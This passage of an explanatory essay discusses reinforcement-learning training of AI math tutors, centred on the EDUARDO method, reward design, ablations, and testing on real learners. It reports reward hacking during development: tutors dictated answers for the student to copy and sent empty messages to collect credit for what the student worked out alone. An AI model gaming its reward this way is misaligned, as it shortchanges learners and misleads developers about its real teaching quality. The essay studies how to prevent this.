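A penalty helps only if it is large enough. Suppose that telling gets the student to 100% and careful teaching gets them to 45%. With *λ* = 0.5, telling scores 0.50, which is still higher than the 0.45 for teaching. With *λ* = 0.75, telling scores only 0.25. The developer has to guess a large enough penalty, and the right value may differ from problem to problem.

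A tutor can also withhold too much. LearnLM 2.0 Flash gave away the solution in only 0.9% of conversations and scored highest for teaching quality, but it raised the student's success rate by 4.3 points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suspect its training penalized giving answers too heavily for students who need more direct help. They also acknowledge that the real measure of learning is a later test on a different problem.

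### How EDUARDO tests its student

EDUARDO moves closer to such a test. Its simulated student is Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers don't ask to act confused, so its mistakes are its own. A lesson works like this:

1. Before the lesson, the student tries a problem 16 times without help.
2. The tutor teaches a similar problem in a conversation of up to 11 tutor turns.
3. The program replaces everything the tutor wrote with the word "(hidden)".
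4. The student tries the first problem another 16 times, and can see only its own messages from the lesson.

Macina and colleagues made the pairs of problems by having Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite existing problems with new numbers or a new story. For example, the lesson might ask for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085 (53) and the test for that of 34,034 (50), so a memorized answer wouldn't help on the test.

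Hiding the tutor's messages is like letting students take their own notes into an exam but not the teacher's. In the running example, a student who wrote "89 healthy people test positive too, so I have to divide by everyone who tests positive" could use that note to solve the problem when 100 people in 1,000 are ill, while a note that said "got it, thanks" would be no help.

The lesson must also meet two pass-or-fail conditions, which another model judges:

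- **Correctness.** The tutor must not say anything false, confirm a wrong step or leave a mistake uncorrected. It also fails if it dictates sentences for the student to repeat.
- **No answer handover.** The tutor must not state the answer before the student does, name the key method before the student has tried anything, or leave the student only arithmetic. Phrasing the key step as a question doesn't get round this, so "What is 9 divided by 9 + 89?" would fail.

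The second condition still allows the tutor to work through a different example, which matters for beginners because they often learn best from worked examples.

The reward depends on how much of the possible improvement the student made, which researchers call the normalized gain. If *before* and *after* are the shares of correct attempts,

gain = (*after* − *before*) / (1 − *before*), if the student improved

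gain = *after* − *before*, if not

A student who goes from 0.40 to 0.55 has improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, a gain of 0.25. The same rise from 0.80 to 0.95 is a gain of 0.75, because there was less left to learn. A fall from 0.40 to 0.30 is a gain of −0.10.

The full reward is then:

reward = gain · *γ*, if the lesson passes both conditions and the gain is positive

reward = gain, if it passes both and the gain is zero or negative

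reward = −0.2, if it fails either condition

*γ* reduces the reward when the tutor is long-winded. It equals 1 if the tutor keeps each reply to 150 tokens and its private reasoning to 512 tokens a turn, and falls as the tutor exceeds these limits. If every reply has 225 tokens and the reasoning stays within its limit, *γ* is 0.8, so the gain of 0.25 gives a reward of 0.20. If the tutor hands over the answer, the reward is −0.2 however much the student improves.

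### Why rewarding learning was not enough

The new problem and the hidden messages might stop the tutor from giving answers, since the student can no longer copy those answers at the test. Macina and colleagues checked this by retraining a 4-billion-parameter tutor several times, leaving out a different part of the method each time. The last column shows how often a separate reward model scored the tutor's reply higher than a human teacher's in lessons from MathDial.

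| Version | Gain | Answer handovers | Preferred to a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two conditions | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tested on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Tutor's messages not hidden | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

Without the two conditions, the tutor gave away the answer in 61% of conversations instead of 31%, but the student's gain hardly changed. The 13% in the last row is misleadingly low, because over a quarter of that tutor's messages were empty and so couldn't reveal the answer. They were empty because the tutor had used up its limit on private reasoning.

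The reason is that the tutor teaches the same problem several times, and training reinforces the lessons that score above the average for that problem. Suppose the tutor teaches well in one lesson and just gives the student the answer in another, and the student gains 0.24 from each.

| Lesson | Reward without the conditions | Compared with the average | Reward with the conditions | Compared with the average |
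|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | +0.22 |
| Hands over the answer | 0.24 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.22 |

Without the conditions, neither lesson scores higher than the other, so training doesn't favour teaching. When the tutor's messages are hidden, telling the learner the answer doesn't help at the test, but it isn't penalised either, and the model tended to do it from the start.

Telling the student the solution can even help it a little, because if the student copies the solution into its own message, the copy remains after the program hides the tutor's words. During development, some tutors exploited this by stating the answer and asking the student to repeat it, so the correctness condition forbids dictation. Other tutors sent messages with no content and got credit for whatever the student worked out unaided.

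People might give a clearer signal than this simulated student. A language model can read a copied solution as easily as one it worked out, whereas people tend to remember more when they explain something to themselves. A test on real learners might therefore distinguish teaching from telling without any extra conditions. But relying on this would be risky, because the eighth-graders whose tutors only prompted them learned about as much as those whose tutors explained freely.

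The researchers trained each version only once, at one size, and a different random start could change the figures. The difference in handovers is far too large to come from the choice of test problems, but the small differences in gain could easily be noise.

### What the tutor learned without a direct reward

The reward has no term for guiding questions or requests for reasons. To see what the largest tutor had learned, Macina and colleagues classified the moves it made before and after training in replayed lessons from TutorMoments.

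| Tutor's move | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a guiding question | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asks the student to justify something | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explains | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplies an answer | 15.5% | 2.2% |

The tutor unsurprisingly explained less and supplied fewer answers, since the handover condition penalizes both. It also asked for justification more often, which is more interesting because it could have turned to hints or analogies instead. It probably did so because a student that explains a step leaves itself a note to use at the test.

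However, the tutor's instructions during training included the advice that students remember what they work out and put into their own words better than what they are told. The training may therefore have partly taught the tutor to follow that advice, rather than to discover the value of justification for itself.

The tutor also learned to stop setting the student independent work, which fell to 0.0% of its moves. Each conversation covered one problem, and practice without the tutor mostly helps on later ones, so setting it brought no reward before the test. This would harm a medical student preparing for Friday's exam, who needs that practice but would spend the week answering the tutor's good questions and not work through a problem alone until the exam.

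The replays suggest that the method improves tutoring overall. With a plain prompt, EDUARDO's largest tutor pushed the student properly in 44% of the moments that called for it, compared with 31% before training. It also avoided giving too much help more often than Claude Opus 4.8, though Opus did better on both measures when the prompt explained what good tutoring required. But in lessons with real pupils on Eedi, the reward model rated the largest tutor's replies above the human teacher's slightly less often after training (82.3%) than before (84.3%).

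None of these results measures whether a person learned anything. EDUARDO trained its tutor with only one student model, Llama 3.1 8B, and only on mathematics, so the tutor may have learned what helps that model rather than what helps people. Unlike a person, the student model doesn't get tired or embarrassed and has no reason to leave.

### Learning from real learners

Some programs already learn from real people, but they mostly choose exercises rather than words, as did the one that Chung and colleagues tested in Taipei. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) uses records of past exercises to choose the next ones. It avoids simulated students because policies that work on them may fail with real ones. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) reports a classroom study of 104 students in which one program imitated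 recorded examples of good choices and another learned to maximize a reward. Both groups learned, as did a third group with no adaptation, but students stayed with the imitating program significantly longer than with the reward-maximizing one.

Even real test results can mislead if developers count only the people who finish the lesson. Suppose 100 people start a lesson on screening tests and 50 would pass a test at the end. If the tutor bores or annoys 40 of the others into leaving, 50 of the remaining 60 pass, and the pass rate rises from 50% to 83% even though nobody has learned anything more. Developers can prevent this by counting everyone who started, but then they have to decide what to assume about the people who left.

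Tests are also rare outside school, so some developers look at what learners do in the conversation. In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) did this with a Dutch company's tutor for high-school pupils. They trained a program to choose among 20 sets of instructions, or prompts, for the tutor according to the subject and topic. For example, a "Coach" prompt gave supportive, step-by-step guidance, and a "Feynman" prompt asked the pupil to teach the tutor.

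The training signal was a score based on 14 yes-or-no questions about the conversation. Some were about the tutor's behaviour and others about the pupil's, such as whether the pupil had answered at least two questions or sent more than three substantial messages. The researchers weighted each question by how well its answers matched experts' ratings of 138 sessions. Curiosity got a negative weight (−0.161), so a pupil who asked a question that went beyond the basics lowered the program's score. The negative weight may be an accident of the small sample, but training on it is still worrying because such questions can be a sign of understanding.

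The researchers then tried the program on 359 real pupils in 656 conversations, and recorded how many pupils went on to do exercises.

| How the tutor's instructions were chosen | Conversations followed by exercises |
|---|---|
| The company's usual instructions | 19.6% |
| The program's first choice | 19.1% |
| A random choice, weighted by the program's preferences | 28.1% |

The 28.1% comes from only about a fifth of the program's conversations. Across all of them, 20.8% led to exercises, which is no clear improvement on 19.6%. Pupils were also not detectably more accurate in the exercises after conversations with higher scores.

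The change in the program's choice of prompt is more informative. With simulated pupils it had come to favour the Feynman prompt, but real pupils' conversations scored higher with the Coach prompt (0.62 against 0.56). The simulation led to the wrong strategy even though it included motivated, average and unmotivated pupils and modelled their writing style on real messages.

### Whether engagement is a better target than approval

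Engagement has a clear advantage over approval because the learner has to do something. Working out how many healthy people test positive, unlike clicking a thumbs-up, takes thought and may itself cause learning. Engagement also doesn't depend on people's beliefs about how much they have learned, which are often wrong.

But a tutor can easily raise engagement without raising learning. It could ask a string of simple questions, as the model trained on next answers tended to do, or keep the conversation going after the learner has understood. Even solving more practice problems doesn't guarantee a better exam result, as the Turkish students with hints showed. The best conversation for the patient who wants to know whether to take a day off may be only two messages long, and training on engagement would penalize it.

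Engagement and approval can't replace a test of what the learner can do afterwards. Engagement is probably the better training target for people who have chosen to learn, provided it means trying problems without help and not just sending messages. Approval is safer for everyone else, since a person who wanted an answer at least knows whether they got one.

### Testing an explanation that has no exam

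Someone who asks a chat model about a letter from a clinic won't take an exam on it, so a developer who wants to train the model on what such people can do afterwards would have to write a test.

A model could do this for many subjects. EDUARDO used Gemini to solve each new problem in a fresh conversation and kept the problem only if the answer matched the intended one. Of its mathematics problems, 98.8% passed. Explanations without numbers can often be followed by a question with a checkable answer too. For example, someone who asked why bond prices fall when interest rates rise could be asked whether a 2-year or a 20-year bond would lose more. It is harder to test someone who asked why the Roman Republic fell, because a judge would have to grade an essay, and the tutor could then learn to please the judge.

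This training should apply only to conversations with people who want to learn. If a developer used the handover condition in every conversation, the model would learn to make the patient work for the 9%. Google's method offers a way to avoid this. LearnLM's teaching conversations start with instructions to teach, so Google can mix them with ordinary conversations in training, and the model learns to teach when there is a reason to. In an ordinary chat, the reason could be something the person says, such as "I keep getting these wrong".

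The most direct evidence would come from a question sent later. A week after an explanation, people who had agreed to it might get a message asking them to solve a new problem without help. If the explanation was about screening tests, a question about faulty tax returns would test transfer better than another question about screening. It would also be kinder to somebody whose mother has since turned out to be ill.

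Few people would answer a later question. Suppose a product gives a million explanations, 2% of people agree to be asked one, and 30% of those reply. That makes 6,000 answers, or 3,000 for each of two versions of the model. If about half the answers are right, the developer could reliably detect a difference of about four percentage points. So 6,000 answers are enough to choose between two versions, but they are far fewer than the roughly 400,000 test attempts in one of EDUARDO's training runs.

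The answers would be more useful for checking the substitutes. A developer could train several tutors with simulated students and see whether the tutors that produced the largest simulated gains also taught people the most. If not, the simulation needs fixing before anyone trains on it further. For a fair comparison, the developer should assign people to the tutors at random and check whether one tutor's learners reply less often than another's.

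### Better simulated lessons

Training with several simulated students would make it harder for a tutor to exploit the habits of one. For the screening test, one student might read every "9%" as a share of the positive results, another might answer "ok" to everything, and a third might leave after two long messages. A fourth could be an epidemiologist who objects to easy questions. Macina and colleagues recommend training with a variety of students, and PEARL scored higher than its starting model with three different simulators, although the scores came from its own judge.

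A varied set of simulated students can still be unrealistic, as the Dutch pupils showed. Students simulated by several language models may all be more patient than people, or all recover from confusion too quickly. Adak and colleagues also warn of circularity when the simulator and the judge share preferences. A developer should keep at least one simulated student out of training, and build some of the others from what real learners have written.

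A penalty for needless questions would discourage the tutor from quizzing people who already understand. PEARL's penalty shows that this can work, but it applied to every extra round and slightly lowered the scores for guidance and for adapting to the student. A better penalty would apply only to questions that don't help. With a simulated student, the developer can find out whether a question helped by replaying the lesson from the same point without it. The figures below are invented and use a penalty of 0.02 for each question.

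| Learner | Gain with the question, after the charge | Gain without it |
|---|---|---|
| Already understands false alarms | 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Thinks healthy people can't test positive | 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.23 | 0.10 |

The tutor would learn to skip the question for the first learner and ask it for the second, as long as it could tell them apart. If the penalty for asking were 0.20, it would skip the question for both and go back to lecturing. A sensible approach is to start with a small penalty and raise it only if real learners complain about being quizzed.

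Training over several sessions would address the loss of independent work. The tutor might help with one problem, give less help with a second and let the student do a third alone, before a test on a fourth. Working alone could then improve the student's final score, so training would reward the tutor for allowing it. Even a sequence of three or four problems in one sitting would probably help, and be much easier to build than a simulation of a whole term.

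Training on longer conversations makes it harder to know which message helped the student. If a student passes after 60 messages, the cause may have been a question near the beginning. Adak and colleagues describe a tradeoff between frequent rewards, which are easy for the model to learn from but also easy to game, and delayed results, which are closer to what the student learned but noisier. A simulated student also doesn't forget over a weekend unless someone programs it to. Removing some of its notes between sessions would crudely imitate forgetting, but nobody knows how closely it would match what people forget.

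### A final test on new people

However a developer trains the tutor, the final test should use people who had no part in the training. EDUARDO used a different judge and a different simulated student for the replays, which is good practice, but both were language models. A tutor that had learned to exploit something language models have in common would pass these replays.

The developer also needs new people for each round of testing. If the developer repeatedly chooses the version that does best with the same group, the model gradually becomes fitted to that group, even if their answers never enter the training data. The questions should also be new, since a tutor can learn to teach only what is on the test.

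The test should include patients who want only a figure, not just learners, so the developer can see whether training the model to teach has made it worse at answering.
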